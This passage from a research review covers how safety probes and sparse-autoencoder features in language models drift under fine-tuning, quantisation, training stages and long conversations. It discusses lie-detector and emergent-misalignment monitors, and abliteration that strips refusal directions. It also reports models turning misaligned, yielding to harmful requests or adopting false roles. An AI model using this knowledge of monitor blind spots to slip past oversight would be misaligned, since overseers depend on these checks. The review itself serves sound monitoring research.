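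The benchmark may also not fully apply to the large models that companies run today. Both of its models are small, and all its LoRA adapters have the same rank. Most of its probes read only the prompt. In 12 further tests, probes that read the model's answer lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The sample is small, but the difference matters for deception monitors, which usually have to judge what the model writes.

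### Lost information and moved information

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer separates the two classes, or because it now separates them along a different direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the activations of the updated models. If a model no longer separated the classes, a new probe would fail too.

In 42 tests, the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. For example, if an update lowers a probe's AUC from 0.85 to 0.75, a new probe that recovers 98% of the loss reaches 0.848. So the updated models still separated the classes, but the old probes used the wrong direction. Similarly, a brain decoder that fails in a new session usually works again after recalibration.

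A new probe could reach the same AUC by using different evidence from the old one. This is less likely because the old probes also recovered when Duan mapped the new activations into the old coordinates without using labels.

Deliberately removing a model's safety training may do more lasting damage. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in 14 models, recomputing the best direction for separating the prompts in each. One was an "abliterated" version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made by editing the weights to remove the direction behind refusals. The separation fell from 5.7 standard deviations to 3.3, and the best direction for separating the prompts turned by about 57 degrees at the layer where the original model separated them best. In an abliterated Gemma model, the separation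 hardly changed.

Even a separation of 3.3 standard deviations would give a new probe an AUC of about 0.99 if the scores were normally distributed. However, Messenger used only 16 pairs of prompts, and the confidence intervals of the two Llama models overlap. Quantisation to 4 bits reduced the separation in the original Llama by just 4.4%, which agrees with Duan's benchmark.

A probe can still recognise harmful requests in a model that rarely refuses them, so a working probe doesn't show that the model's refusals are intact. In DarkIdol, another of Messenger's models and an "uncensored" fine-tune of the same Llama, the probe separated harmful from harmless prompts by 5.5 standard deviations, yet the model complied with 97% of harmful requests.

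### Predicting which probes will fail

Retesting every probe after every update takes labelled data and computing time. Duan therefore trained a separate model to predict, before any retesting, how much an update would change a probe's AUC. Its inputs included the type of update, the probe's subject, layer and original AUC, and the distance between the two classes in the original activations.

Such a predictor is useful only if it works in new situations, so Duan left out one update, one kind of probe, one family of updates or one language model at a time. Duan then compared the predicted order of damage with the actual order using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match. As a baseline, Duan used simple averages from the remaining tests, such as the average damage for each probe and layer.

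| Left out of training | Best average | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One kind of probe | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One language model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor beat the averages by Duan's required margin of 0.05 in every case except a new language model, which is the case a developer with a different model would face. The result for new families of updates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Duan counted LoRA and merged LoRA as two families. When Duan left one out, the other, which is nearly identical, stayed in the training data.

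The averages themselves did well, and most of the predictor's accuracy came from knowing the model, the probe, the update and the layer. A developer with many probes can still use the forecast to decide which ones to check first. When there was time to retest only 30% of the probes, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends the predictor only for setting priorities and advises retesting probes after any fine-tuning.

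### What happens to the features underneath

A probe follows one direction, but a model represents thousands of things at once. Researchers study these with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as Python code. SAEs are expensive to train, so researchers would like to reuse them on fine-tuned versions of a model. As with probes, they then need to check whether drift has made the SAE less accurate.

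The first tests found that an SAE trained on a base model could still work on the chat version. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained an SAE on the base version of Mistral-7B. It explained 68% of the variance in that model's activations and 61% in the chat version's, compared with 69% for an SAE trained on the chat version. The transfer failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training. It also failed on fewer than 1% of tokens, which had extremely large activations, but a little further training of the SAE fixed that. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that in CLIP, a model that links images and text, the original SAE dictionary "effectively collapses" after fine-tuning.

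Kissane and colleagues took the successful transfers as a sign that base and chat models have very similar activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that this was only part of the explanation. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the 2% to 3% added by switching to the fine-tuned chat model.

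The researchers then selected the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat activations clearly differed. The old dictionary still described the chat activations reasonably well, but with different features. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the existing features but changes when they become active. Some difference was inevitable because they had chosen tokens whose activations differed.

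Galichin and colleagues' best evidence comes from refusals in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier research had found a single direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse. Galichin and colleagues approximated it with the 64 base-model features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts in the chat model. Removing this approximation reduced the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%. The 64 features that responded most strongly in the base model had a much weaker effect, and only five features were on both lists.

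The approximation captured only about a quarter of the refusal direction, as measured by its squared length, so fine-tuning may also have created something new. Part of the difference could come from the prompt format, because the researchers used a chat template for one model and plain text for the other. Still, feature drift would explain Duan's retraining result. If harmful prompts activate different features after fine-tuning, a new probe detects prompts that the frozen one misses.

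Comparing whole activation vectors can miss these changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, never fell below 0.96. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity between SAE features was 0.87 at layer 7 and only 0.56 at layer 22.

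A cosine of 0.96 makes the change look smaller than it is. It corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and the difference between two equally long vectors at that angle is 28% as long as either vector, which could easily disturb a probe. The figure for the SAE features probably overstates the change, because a feature switches off completely even when it falls just below its threshold.

Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers, which would matter for where to place a probe. The evidence is a count of 30 altered features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the procedure lists ten features for every unusual direction of change, so the count reflects only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By cosine similarity, safety training altered the features more at layer 22 (0.71) than at layer 7 (0.90).

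Some of these changes are predictable. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems. A quarter of the total change was in 100 features. When they instead put worked solutions into the original model's prompt, 57 of the 100 features that changed most were the same as in fine-tuning. They used the method to forecast performance in other subjects, but it might also show which probes a planned fine-tune could disrupt.

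Quantisation can harm features too. In the earlier paper *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B and counted a feature as surviving if its activity on the same text still correlated above 0.9 with its original activity. At 8 bits, 99% of the features survived, compared with 51% at 6 bits and 12% at 4 bits.

This seems to contradict the probe benchmark, where 4-bit quantisation did little harm to probes. The difference is probably because the benchmark's 4-bit methods round more carefully and because strong features are more robust. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 presumably relies on strong signals. The benchmark's result may not hold for probes that rely on faint signals or for models quantised with cruder rounding.

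Retraining an outdated dictionary does not necessarily restore its individual features. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models for five generations on text written by the previous generation, and trained control models for just as long on real text. The controls mattered because, according to *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, retraining an SAE moves its features even when the model stays the same.

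In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the original SAE did worse with each generation compared with the control, and further training of the SAE largely repaired its reconstructions. Probes that used all the SAE's features also recovered, but probes that used only the best one, two or five did not, because the information was now spread over more features. An SAE's features can rotate within the same space without making its reconstructions worse, so a monitor that relies on a single feature may fail even when the SAE appears to be repaired.

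## How probe directions change over a model's training run

Duan compared finished models with their updated versions, which does not show when the directions that probes use first form or which stages of training move them. The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, the weights saved at many points in a training run. With these, researchers can follow one property from the randomly initialized network to the finished chat model.

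Researchers use two kinds of probe. They train a refitted probe at every checkpoint to see whether a linear probe can find the property there at all. They train a frozen probe at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others to see whether the same direction still works. Comparing the two shows whether the information has moved to a different direction or been lost, as in Duan's retraining test.

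Much of the evidence comes from OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example dialogues. Preference training follows, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, usually comes last.

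### Harmfulness in 39 checkpoints

Maruyama and Pace tracked a harmfulness probe across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the last three from post-training. They used harmful prompts from seven categories, such as violence and privacy violations, and a fixed set of harmless prompts. At each checkpoint, they computed the probe's weight vector w by subtracting the average layer-15 activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. They chose layer 15 because it worked best in the finished model.

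The length of this vector grew early in training, then shrank, and settled after roughly 100,000 to 200,000 of the about 1.4 million steps in the first stage of pretraining. Its direction kept changing for much longer. Directions were similar at neighbouring checkpoints and less similar at checkpoints further apart. The directions formed three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. The sharpest break came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Maruyama and Pace sampled checkpoints every 1,000 steps at first but every 100,000 later, so the boundary between the two pretraining groups may partly reflect the wider gaps. They consider the break at SFT real because it is so pronounced and appears in every category of harm.

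The average activation for harmless prompts moved at the same points in training as the averages for harmful ones. Most of the change therefore seems to affect the whole activation space, not just the way the model represents harm. Maruyama and Pace did not test whether one common rotation would explain the change.

Frozen probe directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but did much worse on the post-trained models. Those from about step 80,000 onwards ranked prompts well both in later pretraining and after post-training. A direction can thus keep working after the break at SFT even though the best direction has rotated, because a rotation barely lowers the AUC of a probe that separates the classes widely.

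The test was also easy. Refitted probes had an AUC above 0.9 even near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing about harm. Even a random network gives different words different activations, and harmful prompts contain different words from harmless ones. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUC at early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. They ran the frozen tests only on the original wording, where even the direction from the untrained network reached a high AUC at late checkpoints. The old directions may therefore have kept working partly because they detected vocabulary.

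Steering provides some evidence that does not depend on ranking prompts. Maruyama and Pace added the directions to the finished model's activations and measured how often it refused. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly and in the expected way, while earlier ones had no reliable effect. Directions from post-trained checkpoints worked much better. By step 100,000 the directions probably capture more than vocabulary, but post-training links what they capture more closely to behaviour.

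### Changes that accuracy does not show

Once a refitted probe is almost always right, its accuracy can show little further change. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) encountered this problem in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, after refitting probes at all 16 layers of 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The probes had to distinguish sentences containing a morally loaded word from matched neutral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy was 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000.

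To look for changes in between, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise a probe tolerates. The noise ε has a standard deviation of σ in every coordinate, and the critical noise σ* is the smallest σ tested that brings accuracy below 60%:

σ* = min {σ : accuracy on x + ε < 0.6}, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

A probe with a low critical noise σ* is fragile. For a linear probe, σ* depends mainly on how far the examples lie from the decision boundary. An example on the correct side at distance m stays there with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example lay at that distance, accuracy would fall to 60% at a σ of about 4m. Two probes with the same accuracy can therefore have very different values of σ*.

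Averaged over the layers, the critical noise σ* fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat. Most of this drop came from a change in the scale of the activations, not from the model's moral distinctions becoming more brittle. If all activations shrink to a quarter of their size, m and σ* do too, although the classes overlap no more than before. Reblitz-Richardson therefore rescaled the activations to the same average size at every layer and checkpoint and refitted the probes. The critical noise was then almost flat, at 13.8 and 15.0.

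Reblitz-Richardson still recommends the raw measure for comparing checkpoints at one layer, arguing that the scale is fixed there. But rescaling removed a trend between checkpoints, which contradicts that claim. Maruyama and Pace also saw activations contract as the larger OLMo 3 was pretrained. The rescaled measure is safer for comparisons both within a layer and across layers.

However, a change in the scale of the activations can change a frozen probe's classifications. If every activation is multiplied by c < 1, the score becomes c(w·x) + b. The bias doesn't shrink with the rest of the score, so examples can cross the threshold even though their ranking is the same. Refitting the probe also refits the bias, so the problem doesn't show up in refitted probes.

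In one comparison, probes with similar accuracy differed in fragility. Starting from step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the model with LoRA on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on texts by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three. After correction for scale, the critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The evidence is thin, because the confidence interval for the difference between the repeated statements and the stories runs from 0.01 to 0.91. Reblitz-Richardson also did not test whether fragile probes fail sooner when frozen, which a developer would want to know.

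Probes for single words also became accurate earlier than probes that need context. Reblitz-Richardson built a harder set of pairs, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Average accuracy passed 70% at step 1,000 on the loaded words, but only at step 5,000 on the harder pairs. By about step 9,000, a probe trained on three types of harder pair classified the fourth type with about 82% accuracy, compared with roughly 60% for a classifier that only counts words. A direction taken from the first few thousand steps may therefore detect mostly vocabulary, as in Maruyama and Pace's tests.

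### Which stage of post-training changes probes most

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) refitted truth probes on a million labelled statements at several checkpoints of OLMo 3. They ruled out most word cues by building pairs of statements that differ only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version names the Marine Corps instead. The table shows their error rates converted to AUC.

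| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.714 | 0.823 |
| End of the first pretraining stage | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| Released base model | 0.889 | 0.928 |
| Final post-trained model | 0.904 | 0.938 |

Truth kept getting easier to read during pretraining, unlike the moral vocabulary in the smaller model. Post-training added little, and nearly all of that gain came by the end of SFT. The SFT, DPO and final checkpoints differed by at most 0.002. The gain was larger when Wu and Wei trained the probes on only 1,000 labels. AUC in the 7B model rose from 0.79 to 0.84 after SFT and 0.86 after DPO, while DPO added nothing further in the 32B model. Truth was probably easier to find after SFT, so the probes needed fewer examples.

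SFT also had the largest effect in a test of memory for the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo-2-7B a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting words, and then asked which task went with one of the names. Refitted probes identified the right task in 78.7% of trials with the base model and 95.3% after SFT, and then their accuracy levelled off. Out of 400 trials, the model itself answered wrongly in 194 before SFT, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning.

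These comparisons do not show that reinforcement learning is harmless to probes. It came last, after SFT had taught the models to behave as assistants, so there may have been less left to change. Ravulapalli and Chadha also studied a version of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct code. On the same kind of memory task, a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy during this training, while a refitted probe fell to 79.2%.

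Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, compared with 98% in Duan's fine-tuned models. The model's answers also got worse, from 59% to 51% correct on lists of ten pairs, so it may have tracked the pairs less well. But this was a single training run, and Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear trend in the refitted probe in another measurement on the same run. The frozen probe's decline is therefore better supported than the estimate of how much information moved and how much was lost.

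None of these studies checked whether a monitor's threshold still held after each stage. The most obvious time to retest a frozen probe is after the base model undergoes SFT, but the probe also needs retesting after later stages.

### The text stays readable while the answer changes

Whether a frozen probe keeps working also depends on where in the prompt it is applied. A language model computes activations at every token, and these can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. When a question follows a text, the activations at the text's tokens therefore cannot depend on the question. The model produces its answer from the last token.

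*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used this difference to separate what a model represents from how it uses that information in its answers. Laubrock gave German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries to six base models and their post-trained versions, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each text. Laubrock then trained probes on each version of a model and applied them to the other. The measure was d′, the number of standard deviations between the two classes' average scores.

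At the text positions, the transferred probes lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth. At the last position, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the layers. A loss of 1 is substantial, because a fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76.

These probes were not completely frozen, because Laubrock standardised each version's activations with that version's own averages and spreads, which removes any shift shared by all the activations. The small losses therefore show that the direction lasted, but they don't show whether an old threshold would still work. Many of the probes for newspaper segments and textbook summaries had reached the highest d′ that the test could measure, which could hide small losses. The chat messages are the fairest test, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

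The models' own answers changed more than the probes at the text positions did. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. In Gemma 3 12B, it fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries. Refitted probes could still decode the information at the last position, though less well on at least one kind of text in four of the six model families.

Post-training can also improve a model's answers without improving the probes' accuracy. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In the base version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, refitted probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the model's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones (d′ = −0.88). After SFT, the answers also separated them perfectly.

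However, when Laubrock refitted a truth probe at each checkpoint using only statements without "not", the probe classified negated statements backwards in the base model and correctly after SFT, with d′ rising from −1.43 to 3.05. The probe would have looked nearly perfect both times on statements without "not", even though SFT had changed what it measured on other statements.

To find which part of the prompt accounted for the change in answers, Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into the other. Halfway through the layers of Apertus and OLMo 2, copying the activations at a textbook summary made practically no difference to the answers, while copying those at the positions after it carried over the whole effect of SFT. The Apertus base model, for instance, kept its d′ of 0.43 with the SFT model's summary activations but fell to −0.42 with those from after the summary.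 This is below the SFT model's own −0.04, so a model with copied activations can behave unlike either original model.

SFT can also change how a model represents the text itself, although in the authorship task it mostly changed the later positions. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text activations accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference on the textbook summaries. For negated statements in OLMo 2, the statement's own activations at layer 12 accounted for 82% of the improvement.

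A small amount of training can change a model's answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. The d′ of its answers on newspaper segments rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On chat messages it fell to −0.58, because the features that distinguished AI-written news did not carry over to chat. The probes at the text positions changed little.

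A probe for a property of the user's text, such as a dangerous request, may last longer if it averages over the text instead of reading only the last token. Duan's harmfulness probes read the last token of the prompt, which may be one reason why fine-tuning damaged so many of them. Nobody has yet directly tested whether averaging helps, and authorship probes may behave differently from harmfulness probes. Averaging over the user's text is less of an option for a deception monitor, which has to read the positions where the model forms its answer.

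### Using drift to detect emergent misalignment

Drift in a fixed direction can also be useful. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code or harmful medical advice may start recommending dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Testing for this at every checkpoint takes a lot of computation because it requires generating many answers and judging them. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it from activations instead.

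Before fine-tuning, they computed directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the model five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, each combined with 30 questions. The normalised difference between the average activations was the direction d. They then froze all seven directions. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed for each trait

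Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d

where h̄ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint k and h̄₀ the average before fine-tuning. This is the common shift w·v that spoils a fixed threshold, measured along seven directions. They read the last token of each prompt, the position where Laubrock found the larger changes.

The researchers trained a separate model, the monitor, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts, using runs on four fine-tuning datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones. Its AUC was 0.989. A monitor that used only the total size of the drift missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, missed 37%.

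The direction of drift matters because harmless fine-tuning also moves activations. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen, but the models trained on them gave almost no misaligned answers. The monitor still missed just 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

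The monitor rarely gives advance warning, however. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before misalignment crossed the 6% limit in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run the full behavioural tests.

The monitor also needs calibration, which can stop working when the training method or model changes. Its training data must include models that became misaligned. When the researchers left out the datasets on harmful advice and extreme sports, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. After calibration on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints in runs that trained all the weights, although its AUC remained above 0.9. On an unseen 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterward.

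It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not make it reliable. The seven shifts measure only distance from the starting point, so a model that starts out misaligned may behave badly without moving far.

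## How a probe's meaning changes with the conversation and the kind of input

A probe can fail even when the model's weights stay the same, because a long conversation or an unfamiliar kind of text produces activations unlike those in the probe's training data. BCI users face a similar change when they move from calibration to live feedback. Fine-tuning mostly weakened a probe's ranking, but a conversation can reverse the ranking on one topic and leave it intact on others.

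### A probe for factual answers

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed a probe for factual answers through several conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model. They prepared yes/no questions, and the factual answer was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", covered basic science and the model's identity. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

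The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. They then fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual. The probe therefore scores both answers to each question, regardless of which one the model would have picked.

To summarise how well the probe separates the two answers, they computed a margin:

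margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score, w·x + b, for answer a to question q. The factual answer to question i is aᵢ⁺ and the false one is aᵢ⁻. If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" a score of −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means that, on the whole, false answers score higher than factual ones. The bias b and any shift that affects both answers equally cancel out, so changing the threshold cannot make a negative margin positive.

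### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first tested a short prompt in which the user tells the model that today is opposite day and asks it to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples follow, including one where the model states that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The researchers then scored generic questions kept out of the training set. After the first exchange, the probe separated factual from false answers much less clearly, and after the examples it scored false answers higher than factual ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and the researchers saw the same pattern in a second model, Qwen3 14B.

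The probe had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Without any earlier conversation, that is the factual answer, so the two matched in the training data. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were factually correct. They used this more robust probe in the later tests. They chose its layer partly by how well it did on generic questions inside the conversations being tested, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the results.

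### Generic facts stay put while the topic flips

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, which had been published, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each turn, they measured the margin for generic questions and for questions about the conversation's topic.

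The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The probe now scored false answers about chakras higher than factual ones, even though its training set had included the opposite-day examples. The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as the table shows.

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
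|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The questions about the model's identity count as generic, but accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model called itself a god. The distinction between generic and topical questions is evidently not sharp. The chakras conversation is the stronger evidence, because the factual answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute.

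This pattern makes the failure hard to notice and correct. A developer who checks a probe with general knowledge questions in the middle of a conversation would find little wrong with it. Reversing the sign of w would correct the scores for chakras but make those for physics wrong. By contrast, a displaced electrode cap affects a brain decoder's readings of all the imagined movements, so a single correction can help with all of them.

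The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could, so the flip did not depend on another model having written the text. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores moved back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

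Fiction had a much weaker effect when the conversation presented it as fiction. The user asked for a story, the model's reply contained one, and the questions followed. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved the margin. A story about a conscious language model also called Gemma moved it somewhat more, but far less than the consciousness conversation did.

The researchers partly undid the change by adding one more exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the model's scripted reply criticises those answers. The margin for chakras questions rose substantially but stayed below zero, and the margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell.

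Larger models may be more affected. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker flip, and the 4-billion version showed little change, though possibly only because it follows long conversations less well. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, so it is unknown how often ordinary conversations have this effect.

### Did the model's belief change, or did the probe never measure truth?

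A flipped direction has two possible interpretations. The conversation may have changed what the model treats as true, in which case the probe still tracks the model's "belief", but that belief no longer matches the facts. Alternatively, the probe may always have measured something like the answer that fits the model's current role, rather than truth. Normally that answer happens to be the true one.

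The difference matters for lie detection. If the model's belief has changed, a false answer is not a lie, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. If the probe instead measures the expected answer, better training data might fix the probe.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change in belief, mainly because the scores swing so quickly during the argument and because replayed text has as strong an effect as the model's own. But a belief that depended entirely on the latest text would produce the same results. Better evidence would come from checking whether some other direction still separates true from false answers while the model plays the role, whether the model still makes the false claim when challenged, and whether it uses the claim in later reasoning.

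von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran the first of these tests. They had three models answer factual questions both as the usual assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant normally says, even if the character would believe it. They then compared eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception.

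At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt. In a separate compliance test, they compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, they asked for the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUCs for four of the existing probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

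| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe: statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

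An AUC near 0.1 on the compliance test means that the probe nearly always ranked a wrong answer that followed the instruction above a right answer that didn't. Much of what these probes had learned to detect was whether an answer followed instructions. The new probe's perfect score on this test is unsurprising, because its training data included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and von Klinski and colleagues labelled the answers by whether they were factually correct. Its score of 0.976 under the character prompts is more informative, because the training data contained no characters. The model's activations still separated true answers from false ones while it played a flat-earther, which supports the second reading.

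Lampinen and colleagues' probe flipped, but the new probe, whose training was very similar, kept an AUC of at least 0.900 on all three models. This difference is puzzling because both teams used Gemma 3 27B. However, von Klinski and colleagues read the token that ends the answer, not the "Yes" or "No", and they set up each character with a single system prompt, not a long conversation. They leave longer conversations to future work. The second reading is therefore well supported for a prompted character but not yet for a model that has drifted into a role over many turns. There are also confounders that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the compliance test and two similar ones almost perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.171 under the character prompts.

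Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used both a truth probe and tests of behaviour. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and examined false claims that people of the time believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Playing a character barely changed the scores of these claims, and even fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised them by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged the fine-tuned models with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", the models maintained 14% of the false claims, compared with 65% of true claims that the character would also have accepted. The models often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

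Emergent misalignment gave different results. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards the true end of the scale. In the behavioural test, the misaligned model defended 56% of the false claims and reasoned consistently from 82%. The first reading fits these results better, but fine-tuning had changed the model's weights. Behaviour alone can also mislead. Models given a more thorough kind of character training defended 62% of the era's false beliefs, although the probe's scores had risen by only 0.12. Applying the same challenge after each turn of the chakras conversation would help show which kind of change occurred there.

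A truth probe should respond to some context, since a premise can make a conclusion more or less likely. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that probes did respond to supporting and contradicting sentences. Moving the activations for a premise along the probe's direction also moved the conclusion's score, so the model seems to use this direction when it draws inferences. This is evidence against the idea that such probes measure only the expected answer. However, context that was irrelevant to the truth often changed the scores too.

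An ordinary follow-up question can reveal that a probe measures something other than truth. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to predict whether they were correct, then froze it. When the user asked the model to answer again and it gave another wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not truth. The result held on new questions for this model but not for four others, so it is evidence about one probe more than a general rule.

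### Harmfulness probes that learn the wording

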